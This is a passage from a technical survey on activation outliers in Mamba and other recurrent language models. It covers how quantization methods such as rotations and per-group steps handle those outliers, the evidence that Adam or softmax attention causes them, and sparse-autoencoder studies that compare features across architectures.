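The input experiments in *Quamba* suggest that a channel that stays large can still reach different peaks on different texts. The original Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 66.62 percent on LAMBADA when the scan's input had a dynamic quantization step, and 55.71 percent when the step was static. A static step has to cover the largest value in any of the sample texts, so the gap suggests that most texts don't come close to that value.

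Differences between channels also seem fairly stable in vision models built on Mamba. Xu and colleagues used only 128 images to set all their steps and rescaling factors for image models, and accuracy on the full test set fell by less than one point. Fixed factors could hardly have worked so well if the large channels had changed completely from image to image.

This stability makes outliers convenient to handle, but we can't learn much from it about what they represent. If a channel is large on every text, its large size doesn't identify any particular kind of text. Smaller variations in its size might, but these studies measured only how large the channels were, not which words made them larger or smaller.

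### Rotations spread an outlier over many channels

*Quamba* applies a Hadamard rotation to the scan's large outputs. The rotation replaces each channel with a sum of all the channels, some with their signs flipped, divided by the square root of the number of channels. With four channels, (100, 2, 1, 1) becomes (52, 49, 50, 49). The largest value is about half what it was, so the rounding step can be about half as large. In a vector with 5,120 channels, a single outlier would shrink by a factor of about 72.

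The rotation doesn't change what the model computes, because the output matrix can undo it. This doesn't work for the scan's input, because the scan must run on the original channels. Another version of the method therefore rotates the input, rounds it and rotates it back before the scan. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, this version averaged 62.4 percent on six tasks, against 62.2 percent for clipping the input. But on a small GPU it took 67.8 milliseconds per generated token, compared with 60.2 for clipping and 103.6 for the unquantized model.

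The next table shows average accuracy on the six tasks with 8-bit weights and activations.

| Parameters | Unquantized | No remedy | Clip the input | Rotate the output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 44.7 | 37.4 | 38.7 | 41.8 | 43.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 59.7 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 50.8 | 58.4 |
| 2.8 billion | 63.0 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 56.4 | 62.2 |

In the largest model, clipping alone added 2.6 points and rotation alone added 10.5, but together they added 16.3. Fixing one side of the scan evidently helps less when the other side is still badly rounded.

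A Hadamard rotation can also make matters worse. If two channels always have equal values, each with a variance of 1, the rotation puts their sum in one channel and their difference in the other. The variances become 2 and 0. Xu and colleagues therefore first rotate the vector onto its principal components, which are uncorrelated, and then apply the Hadamard rotation. On the data used to find the components, every channel then has the same variance,

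$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_j,$$

where $m$ is the number of channels and $\lambda_j$ is the variance along component $j$.

They use this combined rotation mainly in the residual stream, where the weights can absorb it. For the inner channels, they rescale each channel before a Hadamard rotation. SiLU normally prevents the weights from absorbing this rescaling, so they replace it with $x\,\sigma(sx)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $s$ is the channel's scaling factor. Dividing the gate's input by $s$ then divides its output by $s$, and the output matrix can multiply by $s$ to compensate.

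The table gives accuracy for 8-bit versions of two language models and three image models. The language figures are averages over five tasks, and the image figures are for ImageNet, a standard image classification test. Vim and Mamba-ND are families of vision models built on Mamba.

| Model | Unquantized | Plain rounding | Hadamard rotation | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-790M | 54.8 | 44.9 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
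| Mamba-2.8B | 62.2 | 58.4 | 59.3 | 62.1 |
| Vim-T | 76.1 | 37.4 | 59.3 | 75.6 |
| Vim-B | 80.3 | 52.2 | 73.8 | 80.1 |
| Mamba-ND (2D, base size) | 83.0 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 82.8 |

Plain rounding lowered Vim-B's accuracy by 28 points but the Mamba-ND model's by less than one. Both models classify the same images and run a separate scan in each channel, so separate scans alone don't make a model hard to quantize.

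The two remedies also helped by different amounts in the two models. In Vim-T, the combined rotation raised accuracy from 37.4 to 48.4 percent, and adding the treatment for inner channels raised it to 75.6 percent. In Mamba-790M, the rotation raised accuracy from 44.2 to 51.3 percent, and adding the inner-channel treatment raised it only to 53.8 percent. The residual stream therefore seems to cause more of the accuracy loss in the language model, and the inner channels more in the image model, although the order in which Xu and colleagues added the remedies may have affected how much each appeared to help.

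RWKV-4 would be harder to treat this way because its token shift rules out most rotations of the residual stream. Rescaling is still possible, since the normalization step can shrink a large channel and the matrices after the token shift can enlarge it again.

### Separate steps for heads and channels in Mamba-2

Clipping works much less well in Mamba-2. In the 8-billion-parameter model, combining clipping with rotation of the output gave 54.0 percent on LAMBADA, compared with 70.9 percent without quantization. One reason may be that the range differs between heads, as Kim and colleagues observed, so a single cap and step can't suit them all.

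*Quamba2* sorts the heads into four clusters with similar ranges, then sorts the channels in each cluster into four groups. Each of the 16 groups gets its own quantization step. The method chooses the groups in advance, so it relies on the same channels staying large. It also relies on being able to reorder channels, because it rearranges the weights to place the channels of each group next to each other. $B$ and $C$ also get a separate step for each of their groups.

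Kim and colleagues also use 8-bit numbers inside the scan. Mamba-2 processes text in stretches, and the matrix multiplication that builds up the memory within a stretch adds over tokens, not channels. Each inner channel can therefore have its own quantization step without slowing the addition.

The table compares the average accuracy of the three methods on six tasks, with 8-bit weights and activations.

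| Mamba-2 model | Unquantized | Clipping and rotation | *Quamba2* | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 59.5 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 59.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 63.8 | 56.5 | 62.5 | 63.2 |
| 8 billion | 70.7 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

In the original Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, *Quamba2* improved on clipping and rotation only slightly, from 62.0 to 62.2 percent. The larger gains in Mamba-2 fit the idea that the main problem there is the difference in range between heads and channels, although *Quamba2* also changed how it rounded $B$ and $C$.

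Outliers don't always make rounding more harmful. Before building up the memory, Kim and colleagues' method multiplies each token's input by its step size and by the fraction that will survive to the end of the stretch. This produces pronounced outliers but barely increases the rounding error. They attribute the small increase to sparsity, because most of the other values are now close to zero. In a head that forgets quickly, for example, only the last few tokens of a stretch keep sizeable values. Rounding the earlier ones to zero does little harm, since they would have contributed almost nothing to the memory.

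*Q-Mamba* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) reports that the memory itself also has outliers, in particular channels and in particular state entries. It handles them with separate scales for the channel and state axes.

Kim and colleagues also tried their method on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning version of Nemotron-H, quantizing only the scan and not the attention layers or MLPs. Average accuracy fell from 73.1 to 73.0 percent, and perplexity rose from 8.42 to 8.65.

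## Does per-channel mixing cause outlier channels?

Per-channel mixing probably doesn't cause outliers in the residual stream. Nazari and colleagues trained models that differed only in their sequence mixers, and those with a separate decay for each key channel had weaker residual outliers than those with ordinary attention. Whether per-channel mixing causes outliers in the inner channels of the original Mamba is still an open question, because no model in that comparison has such channels.

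### Four possible causes

In Mamba, the scan is the obvious candidate cause. It can turn equal inputs into very unequal outputs when some channels accumulate more than others, which could explain large inner channels. It is harder to see how the scan would produce one large residual channel, because the output matrix mixes all the inner channels before the block adds its output to the residual stream.

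Another possible cause is the softmax function, which ordinary attention uses to make each head's weights positive and add up to 1. Even when nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its weight has to go somewhere. In trained transformers it often goes to the first token or a punctuation mark, called an attention sink. An extreme value in the residual stream can mark a token as the sink. Earlier work by Bondarenko and colleagues linked outliers to heads that training pushes toward leaving the residual stream unchanged, and reduced the outliers by clipping the softmax or adding a gate. A pure Mamba model has no softmax, so if this explanation is right, it shouldn't need such outliers.

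The remaining two possible causes are the Adam optimizer and the learned weights that normalization applies to each channel. Both treat the channel axes differently from other directions.

These explanations partly account for different things. Softmax could explain why a model needs a very large component somewhere in the stream, but not why that component lies along one channel. A component in a random direction would spread thinly over all the channels. Normalization weights and Adam could explain why the large component is concentrated in one channel instead.

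### Adam explains why outliers line up with channels

As described earlier, Elhage and colleagues still found outliers when normalization treated every channel alike, which rules out the normalization weights.

They then trained two transformers with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. In one, every layer used the same rotation, so the layers shared one set of axes and the stream had another. Kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in the stream's axes but high in the layers' axes. In the other transformer, every read and every write had a different rotation, and only small traces of the outliers remained, mainly in early layers. Both models predicted text as well as the ordinary one. A transformer therefore doesn't need outliers that line up with its channels, and the alignment appears where many layers share the axes of their weight matrices.

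Adam also depends on those axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Ignoring the minus sign, gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 4). Adam divides each entry by a running estimate of its typical size, so its first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's first step is along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. Gradient descent moves in the same direction with either set of axes.

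Unlike Elhage and colleagues, Caples and Neuhaus also trained a model without Adam, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. The gradient descent run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent.

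This is strong evidence that Adam causes the alignment, at least in a small transformer, but it doesn't show that Adam creates the large component. A large component spread over all the channels doesn't show up in kurtosis, so the model trained with gradient descent may have had one.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) studies models built from pairs of matrix factors. It reports that rotating the factors' shared axes rotates the updates in the same way under gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared scale, but not under ordinary Adam. Training models with these other optimizers would therefore be a further test of whether Adam's separate rescaling causes the alignment. If it does, their kurtosis should be much lower than with ordinary Adam.

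Muon is the most practical of these to check in large models, since the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of it. But *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that engineers who use Muon usually still train the embeddings with Adam. These are the first vectors written into the residual stream, so a model trained mostly with Muon could still acquire preferred axes from Adam.

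Removing Adam's dependence on the axes may also hurt training. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trained transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameters. This doesn't contradict the success of Elhage and colleagues' rotated models, because Adam still worked on the ordinary entries of each weight matrix in those models.

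### Matched models with different sequence mixers

The optimizer can't be the reason some models have stronger outliers than others trained the same way. Nazari and colleagues trained eleven models on 100 billion tokens with the same recipe. Two are attention models, one of which also normalizes queries and keys. The other nine are recurrences that combine each kind of decay (none, one per head, or one per key channel) with each of three ways of writing to memory: plain addition, a gate on the strength of the write, or that gate plus the delta rule.

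The table shows the percentage increase in perplexity from storing weights and activations in 4 bits. Each range covers the models in that row.

| Sequence mixer | No rotation | Rotate the residual stream | Rotate inside the MLP | Rotate both, and the mixer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 92–98 | 37–38 | 47–48 | 11 |
| Recurrence without decay | 68–111 | 47–48 | 29–54 | 12–13 |
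| One decay per head | 54–57 | 40–43 | 21–25 | 11–12 |
| One decay per key channel | 45–49 | 33–37 | 18–21 | 9–11 |

With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the increase was only 5 to 7 percent in every model, so nearly all the damage comes from rounding activations to 4 bits.

The models in the bottom row, which have separate decays, were the easiest to quantize. They should have been the hardest if separate decays created residual outliers. Switching from one decay per head to one per key channel reduced quantization damage by 4 to 12 percentage points across all three ways of writing to memory. Each combination had only one model, so some of that difference could be chance, but nothing in the results suggests that separate decays make outliers worse.

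The second column indicates that the difference lies in the residual stream. Rotating it reduced the increase by 55 to 62 points in the attention models but by only 11 to 14 points in the models with separate decays, which left the two groups nearly equal. Residual kurtosis also closely tracked the damage from rounding across all eleven models.

Lower quality doesn't explain why the models with separate decays were easier to quantize. Their perplexity at full precision was 15.9 to 16.6, close to the attention models' 15.7.

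However, softmax can't be the only cause of outliers. Plain linear attention, which has neither softmax nor decay, has the highest figure in the table, 111 percent. Adding a write gate lowered it to 82 percent, and adding the delta rule as well lowered it to 68 percent. In models that already had decay, these additions made little difference.

Nazari and colleagues suggest that decay reduces the need for outliers because it already lets a model give some tokens more weight. Their results fit a broader version of this idea, in which a model that can't easily ignore or overwrite tokens uses extreme activations to make a few of them stand out. They haven't tested the mechanism directly.

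### Attention relies on its largest channel

In the attention models, one residual channel was far larger than the rest and stayed roughly constant across tokens and layers. Nazari and colleagues removed the largest channel from the input to the queries and keys, and separately from the input to the values.

| Sequence mixer | Perplexity increase, removed before queries and keys | Removed before values |
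|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 1,691% | 7.6% |
| Softmax attention with normalized queries and keys | 419% | 9.8% |
| One decay per key channel, with write gate and delta rule | 2.2% | 1.1% |

The attention models therefore use the channel mainly to determine which positions to attend to. The earlier comparison of zeroing and averaging showed that they rely mostly on a constant value in that channel. This agrees with *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), which tracked individual channels during the training of a one-billion-parameter transformer. An ordinary channel had values centred on zero, whereas the outlier channels had averages well away from zero. The outlier channels appeared early in training, mostly in the inputs to layers that read the residual stream.

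Removing the largest channel before queries and keys raised perplexity by 2 to 5 percent in the six recurrences with decay and by 4 to 18 percent in the three without it. These ranges overlap, so decay isn't what separates the models in this test. In the recurrence with a write gate but no decay, 4-bit rounding raised perplexity by 82 percent, almost as much as in attention, but removing the channel raised it by only about 5 percent. A model's activations can therefore be hard to round even when the model doesn't depend heavily on its largest channel.

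### In hybrids, extreme values appear just before attention

Hybrid models contain both attention and recurrent layers, so they show where large values arise within one network. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies massive activations, which are extreme values at a particular token and channel. Ten of the models in the study had two attention layers and 22 recurrent layers each. The recurrent layers in each model used one of five recurrences: HGRN, gated linear attention, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet or RetNet, which has fixed decays.

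For each of 500 texts, they found the token that attracted the most attention and recorded its largest residual value after every layer. Within a run of recurrent layers, this value was highest immediately before the next attention layer in 99.4 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Picking a layer at random would identify the highest value 9 percent of the time.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The attention sink is usually the first token, whose activations can't depend on the rest of the text, so the 500 texts aren't 500 independent tests. Tokens that weren't sinks also peaked just before attention in 41 to 94 percent of cases, but their peaks were typically no more than 1.5 times the highest earlier value in the same run of layers, compared with 1.9 to 28 times for sinks.

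The pattern was slightly less regular in 12 public hybrid models from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, where the figure ranged from 75 to 100 percent.

A training experiment gives better evidence that attention is responsible. Su and colleagues trained Gated DeltaNet models with a single attention layer at layer 4, 12 or 20. The spike formed just before that layer each time, although it was weak at layer 4. Every model used a version of Adam, so the optimizer can't explain why the spike moved.

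They also varied the gates in the model with attention at layer 12. Adding an output gate to the one attention layer greatly reduced the spike, while removing the gates from all 23 recurrent layers enlarged it only moderately. This fits the softmax explanation, because a gate lets an attention layer add almost nothing to the residual stream without a sink.

In one model, layer 11 wrote a very large value into a single channel at the sink token. The attention in layer 12 concentrated on that token, and layer 12 then added a value of the opposite sign that cancelled most of the first.

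Normalization helps explain why the value is useful. Suppose a residual vector has 1,024 channels, where one is 1,000 and the rest are 1 or −1. Dividing by the root mean square leaves about 32 in the large channel and ±0.03 in the others. The attention layer then receives nearly the same vector whatever the token's other channels contain, which makes the token a reliable place to put unused attention. The division has this effect even if all channels share one normalization weight.

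More attention layers made the large values last longer. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models with two attention layers, the values between the spikes averaged 7 to 27 percent of the lower neighbouring spike. With eight attention layers, they averaged 78 to 93 percent.

HGRN is the most relevant of the five recurrences because, as in Mamba-1, each of its output channels has its own decay. With two attention layers, it had the lowest figure, 7 percent, while the others ranged from 18 to 27 percent. We would expect the opposite if this kind of per-channel mixing sustained residual outliers. The evidence is limited, since HGRN had the highest figure with eight attention layers.

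### Deleting four values from one token

Su and colleagues also tested whether hybrids need the spikes. They zeroed the first token's four largest residual channels at the input to each attention layer in six Gated DeltaNet hybrids. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent, and perplexity rose from 11.6 to 20.1. Accuracy fell most on tasks that required finding information in the text. It dropped from 36.9 to 4.3 percent on the hardest synthetic retrieval task, but only from 70.1 to 66.8 percent on questions about everyday physics.

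They ran controls on four retrieval tasks in the two hybrids with the most attention layers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Change to the first token's four channels | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 47.1 |
| Zero the four largest | 4.5 | 28.9 |
| Replace the four largest with their averages over tokens | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Zero four others at random | 29.3 | 47.1 |
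| Zero the four largest, but keep the original normalization factor | 15.2 | 22.3 |

Deleting a huge value also makes normalization enlarge everything else in the vector. The last row shows the results when this is prevented. The smaller model did better and the larger one did worse, but both remained well below normal, so this side effect doesn't explain most of the loss.

Replacing the values with averages did substantial harm here but little in Nazari and colleagues' attention models. If a channel is large at every token, its average is also large, so the replacement preserves the constant that attention depends on. If the extreme value occurs mainly at the first token, the average is much smaller, and the replacement removes the spike.

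The random control has the same weakness as in Mamba because four ordinary channels are much smaller than the four largest. Su and colleagues looked for other channels whose removal would change the vector by a similar amount and found none at any attention layer. The experiment shows that these models depend on their spikes, but it can't separate the effect of which channels are removed from the effect of how large those channels are.

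Su and colleagues' plots include models without any attention layers, but these measurements exclude them. Finding a sink requires attention weights, which these models lack, and they have no position just before attention to check. Nazari and colleagues' comparison is better evidence for models with only recurrences.

### What this leaves open for Mamba

Pierro and Abreu found residual outliers in pure Mamba models, where softmax can't be the cause, and zeroing them badly damaged the models. This is compatible with the finding that recurrences with decay have weaker outliers than attention, because weaker outliers can still matter. In the six recurrences with decay, removing the largest channel from all of the mixer's inputs raised perplexity by 7 to 24 percent.

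Pierro and Abreu's intervention was also more severe. They removed every channel that met their definition of an outlier, while Nazari and colleagues removed one. A Mamba model has no separate MLP layers, so zeroing channels at the input to every block affects everything the blocks read from the stream. In Nazari and colleagues' models, the MLPs still received the full vector. Neither study tested both Mamba-1 and a transformer with the same intervention, so we can't tell from their figures which model depends more on its outliers.

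Each of Mamba-1's inner channels has its own memory length, so some can grow larger than others because they accumulate different amounts. In the models with separate decays that Nazari and colleagues trained, the decays belong to key channels, so no output channel has its own memory length.

The matched comparison included a rotation of the vector entering the mixer's output matrix, the closest counterpart to the output of Mamba's gated scan. Used alone, this rotation reduced the increase in perplexity by only 2 to 8 percentage points. In Mamba-1, rotating the corresponding vector was one of the most effective remedies for 8-bit rounding. Large inner channels may therefore be particular to Mamba-1, but the rounding methods also differed. Nazari and colleagues gave each group of 128 channels in this vector its own rounding step, so an outlier could affect only its own group.

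Mamba's inner outliers could come from its gate as well as its scan. The gate multiplies the inner channels one by one, as many MLPs do with their hidden channels. Rotating the MLP's hidden layer helped in all eleven models, including those with attention, so large values arise there without a scan.

The missing experiment is to train Mamba-1 with and without separate decays while leaving its convolution, gate and output matrix unchanged. Each version would need two training runs, one with Adam and one with an optimizer that doesn't depend on the axes. If separate decays cause the inner outliers, sharing the decays should shrink those outliers under both optimizers. If Adam aligns the residual outliers with channels, changing the optimizer should lower residual kurtosis in both versions. Changing the optimizer might not remove the inner outliers, because the convolution, SiLU and gate already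 distinguish the inner axes from other directions.

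## Do single channels carry readable meanings, or are learned features needed?

Researchers have found readable units in Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and a Hyena-based genome model, but nearly all of them are learned features that each combine many channels. Researchers have hardly tested whether single channels are readable. The most direct test, on a small Mamba model of stock prices, found almost nothing. No published study seems to have scored Mamba's inner channels and learned features from the same vector by the same method, so the case for features rests on indirect evidence.

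### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Under superposition, a feature can lie along a direction that isn't aligned with any single channel. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network used to find such directions. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, an SAE takes activations from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a layer, and learns to reconstruct them while keeping only a few features active.

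For an activation vector $x$, a common version computes

$$z_j = \operatorname{ReLU}(e_j^{\top}x + b_j), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\,d_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction. The list of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than $x$ has channels. Training adjusts $e_j$, $b_j$ and $d_j$ to make this loss small:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j.$$

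The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features or large activations. Another version drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

Suppose a vector has two channels and the dictionary has the directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0). Let $e_j$ equal $d_j$, and let every bias be −1. For the vector (3, 4), the three dot products are 5, 0 and −3, so the activations are 4, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), and its squared error is 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 1.4.

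For the vector (3, −2.25), the activations are 0, 2.75 and 0. The first channel equals 3 in both cases, although a different feature is active each time, so a reader can't tell from that channel alone which feature is active.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't reveal a unique set of true features, and that a low training loss doesn't guarantee interpretability. Researchers still have to check what each feature responds to.

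### Matching features and scoring readability

Two models have different dictionaries, so researchers match their features by behaviour. They run both models on the same text and look for features that respond to the same tokens. The table compares three features from one model with feature A from another on a five-token text.

| Feature | Activation at each token | Correlation with A | Jaccard similarity with A |
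|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 4, 0, 2, 0 | – | – |
| B | 0, 2, 0, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0, 1, 0, 4, 0 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| D | 0, 2, 0, 0, 1 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Correlation depends on how strongly the features respond. Jaccard similarity depends only on which tokens they respond to. It is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Feature C responds to the same tokens as A but responds most strongly to a different one, so its correlation with A is low. Feature D shares only A's strongest token, yet its correlation with A is higher.

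A match doesn't show that either feature is readable. To score readability, researchers usually collect the passages where a unit is most active and ask a person or a language model whether the passages have something in common. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten passages of 17 tokens for each feature, along with the activation at every token. They asked it to score each feature from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions).

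They also compared some of GPT-4o's scores with human ratings and found weak agreement. The scores accounted for 17 percent of the variance in human ratings of consistency and 29 percent in ratings of pattern complexity. Averages over thousands of features can still be informative, but a single feature's score is not very reliable.

The same method would work for a channel if it covered both large positive and large negative values, which may correspond to different things. These SAE features are never negative, so they don't need this adjustment. A fair test would also use random directions in the same vector as a control.

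### Direct tests of single channels

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, examined whether the step sizes of individual inner channels differ between rising, falling and sideways markets. They used a six-layer Mamba model trained on about 21 years of daily data for large American companies. An earlier version of the study concluded that 497 to 512 of the 512 channels in a layer carry information about these market states, but they have now withdrawn that claim.

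One problem was that the earlier version counted channels by statistical significance. With 200,000 independent observations, a market label that explained only 0.01 percent of the variation in a channel's step size would be highly significant. The model had also received some of the inputs that defined the labels, and part of its training had taught it to predict them.

Roy and colleagues then removed those inputs and that part of the training, and used market labels from data the model hadn't seen. The type of market now explained only about 3 percent of the variance in a channel's step size, averaged over the channels they had selected as most responsive. Average step sizes differed by about 1 percent between rising and falling markets.

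This is good evidence against the original claim, but we can't conclude much from it about channels in language models. The financial model couldn't predict returns on new data, so it may have had no useful representation of market conditions. The test also covered only one property, and a channel that doesn't encode market conditions could have some other readable meaning.

In the knockout experiments on Mamba, Endy and colleagues call the slowest-decaying third of channels "context-dependent features" and the fastest third "context-independent". They assigned these labels from the decay parameters rather than by examining text. A channel's decay rate affects how long it can hold information, but doesn't show what the information is about.

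### Features match across architectures better than channels do

Wang and colleagues (2024) compared channels and features indirectly. They trained SAEs on the residual stream after every block of Mamba-130M and of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. Both streams have 768 channels, and each SAE has 24,576 features. For every Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the most correlated feature over a million tokens.

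A search over hundreds of thousands of candidates can produce high values by chance, so they also matched Pythia's features against equally sparse random dictionaries. They repeated the search in a second Pythia model trained from a different random start, and in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

| Units in Pythia | Where they looked for the best match | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
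| SAE features | Mamba's SAE features | 0.681 |
| SAE features | A second Pythia model's SAE features | 0.725 |
| SAE features | A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| SAE features | Random dictionaries | About 0.2 or less |
| MLP neurons | Mamba's inner channels after SiLU | 0.291 |
| MLP neurons | Random control | 0.078 |

Pythia's features matched Mamba's almost as well as they matched those of a second Pythia model, with an average match of 0.681 compared with 0.725. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. Matching features also tended to appear at similar relative depths.

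The results held in models with 2.8 billion parameters, where the average match with Mamba was 0.792. They were weaker for an RWKV model with 169 million parameters. The average was 0.61 when matching Pythia's features to RWKV's and 0.49 in the other direction. The corresponding averages for Pythia and Mamba were 0.68 and 0.74.

The features with the highest correlations were mostly simple, such as ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Features with more abstract themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two such features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, like features A and C above. Features whose best match had a correlation below about 0.2 were mostly unreadable.

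Single units matched much less well, averaging 0.291. This suggests that Mamba's inner channels don't line up one by one with a transformer's neurons, but it doesn't show that the channels are unreadable. A Mamba channel could have a clear meaning that no Pythia neuron shares, and Pythia's neurons may be polysemantic too. The search also covered about 590,000 SAE features but only about 37,000 channels, so there were more chances of a good match among the features, although the random controls partly account for this.

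The neuron comparison also lacked a baseline between two Pythia models. In the first version of the study, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had close counterparts even between transformers of the same design. The low figure for Mamba may therefore reflect a general weakness of matching single units.

### Mamba and transformers copy text in a similar way

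Two models can have similar features but use them differently, so Wang and colleagues also compared how the models complete a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the model should predict "Potter". In transformers, one attention head records at each token which token came before it. A later head uses this record to find the token that followed the earlier "Harry".

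In Mamba-130M, replacing layer 17's memory with the memory from a text in which a different word had followed "Harry" lowered the correct token's logit, or raw output score, by 8 to 10. A drop of 8 divides the token's odds against an unaffected alternative by about 3,000. Replacing layer 20's memory lowered the logit by no more than about 2, and replacing the memory in most other layers had little effect.

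The short convolution in layer 17 combines neighbouring tokens, as the transformer's first head does. Surprisingly, the information about "Harry Potter" enters the layer's memory one token after "Potter". The convolution reaches back three tokens, so it still covers both words at that point. The researchers don't know why this delay occurs.

Layer 17 of this model also had one of the longest memories in the earlier measurements. But the researchers replaced the memory of all its inner channels at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few channels do the copying or many share it.

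### What the 99.98 percent figure measures

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger result: 99.98 percent of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature in Pythia-70M. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the residual stream halfway through Mamba and used an existing SAE with 32,768 features from halfway through Pythia. For each Mamba feature, they found the highest Jaccard similarity with any Pythia feature over 10 million tokens.

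A feature counted as aligned if this similarity exceeded 0.35. The highest similarity for any feature was only 0.41. If two features are active on equally many tokens, a similarity of 0.41 means that about 58 percent of the tokens that activate one also activate the other. At the 0.35 cutoff, the overlap is about 52 percent.

The researchers chose the cutoff after seeing that all the similarities lay between 0.23 and 0.41, and they acknowledge that they had no chance baseline. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would have a similarity of 0.33 by chance. Features in a good dictionary should be active far less often, but the comparison counted a feature as active whenever its activation was above zero.

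The narrow range is also hard to reconcile with *Towards Universality*, where some features matched almost perfectly and others hardly at all. The 99.98 percent figure therefore can't support the claim that the two models represent nearly the same concepts.

In a case study from the same work, one Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades, capital letters in foreign words and times in tables. Its closest Pythia counterpart responded only to the times. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces unrelated items into one feature, but they note that Mamba's smaller dictionary could have the same effect. Either way, a learned feature can be as polysemantic as a channel.

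### WriteSAE describes what a layer stores

A dictionary trained on the residual stream can't replace part of a matrix-shaped memory, because its features are vectors. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses dictionary entries, called atoms, that have the same form as a write to the memory. In Gated DeltaNet, the write at each token is proportional to $k_t v_t^{\top}$, and each atom is a product $a_i b_i^{\top}$, where $a_i$ lies along the key channels and $b_i$ along the value channels. In a head with 128 channels of each kind, an atom needs 256 numbers, whereas an unrestricted matrix would need 16,384.

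Young trained the dictionary to rebuild a single head's memory as a sum of a few atoms. Most experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that combines Gated DeltaNet layers with attention. In one head of layer 9, 316 of the 2,048 atoms were active on validation text. One responded to punctuation next to list numbers, another to pieces of newly introduced proper names, and a third to the continuation of factual passages. These are selected examples, so they don't show what share of the atoms is readable.

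To test whether an atom captures what the model wrote, Young replaced the write at one token with the most active atom and let the model continue. In comparison runs, Young either deleted the write or replaced it with a random atom of matching strength. The learned atom disturbed the model's output less than deletion did at 92.4 percent of 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B and at 88.1 percent of 2,500 positions in a Mamba-2 model.

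Beating deletion is a modest standard. In layers 1, 9 and 17 of the Qwen model, the median disturbance was 27, 63 and 29 percent smaller with the atom than with deletion, so most of the disturbance remained in layers 1 and 17. Atoms beat deletion only 48 percent of the time in a head of the larger Qwen3.5-4B and about 45 percent of the time in RWKV-7, both below the 50 percent expected by chance.

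Young also derived a formula for how an atom written at token $s$ changes the score of a possible next token at a later position $t$:

$$\Delta\text{score} \approx \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}\alpha_r\Big)\,(a_i^{\top}q_t)\,(b_i^{\top}u).$$

Here $\alpha_r$ is the head's decay factor, $q_t$ is the query, and $u$ is the direction in the value channels that raises the token's score. The effect depends on how much of the atom remains after decay, how well the query matches its address, and how well its content matches the token. The formula leaves out the delta rule's corrections, which is reasonable if later keys are nearly perpendicular to $a_i$.

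For eight atoms, the formula accounted for a median of 98 percent of the variation in the measured effects. In a broader test with 2,000 edits, it predicted the direction of the change 84.6 percent of the time, but the predicted and measured sizes correlated at only 0.16. The formula didn't work in Mamba-2.

The form of the write doesn't explain why the method works better in some models than in others. Young suggests that the method works best where each write is a single product of two vectors, and describes Mamba-2 and gated linear attention as having diagonal updates instead. But the write in both of those models is also a product of two vectors.

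The product form wasn't always necessary either. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young also trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened memory and reduced each of its features to the nearest product of two vectors. These replacements beat deletion 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 91.3 percent for WriteSAE at the same positions. In Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better by 6.6 percentage points.

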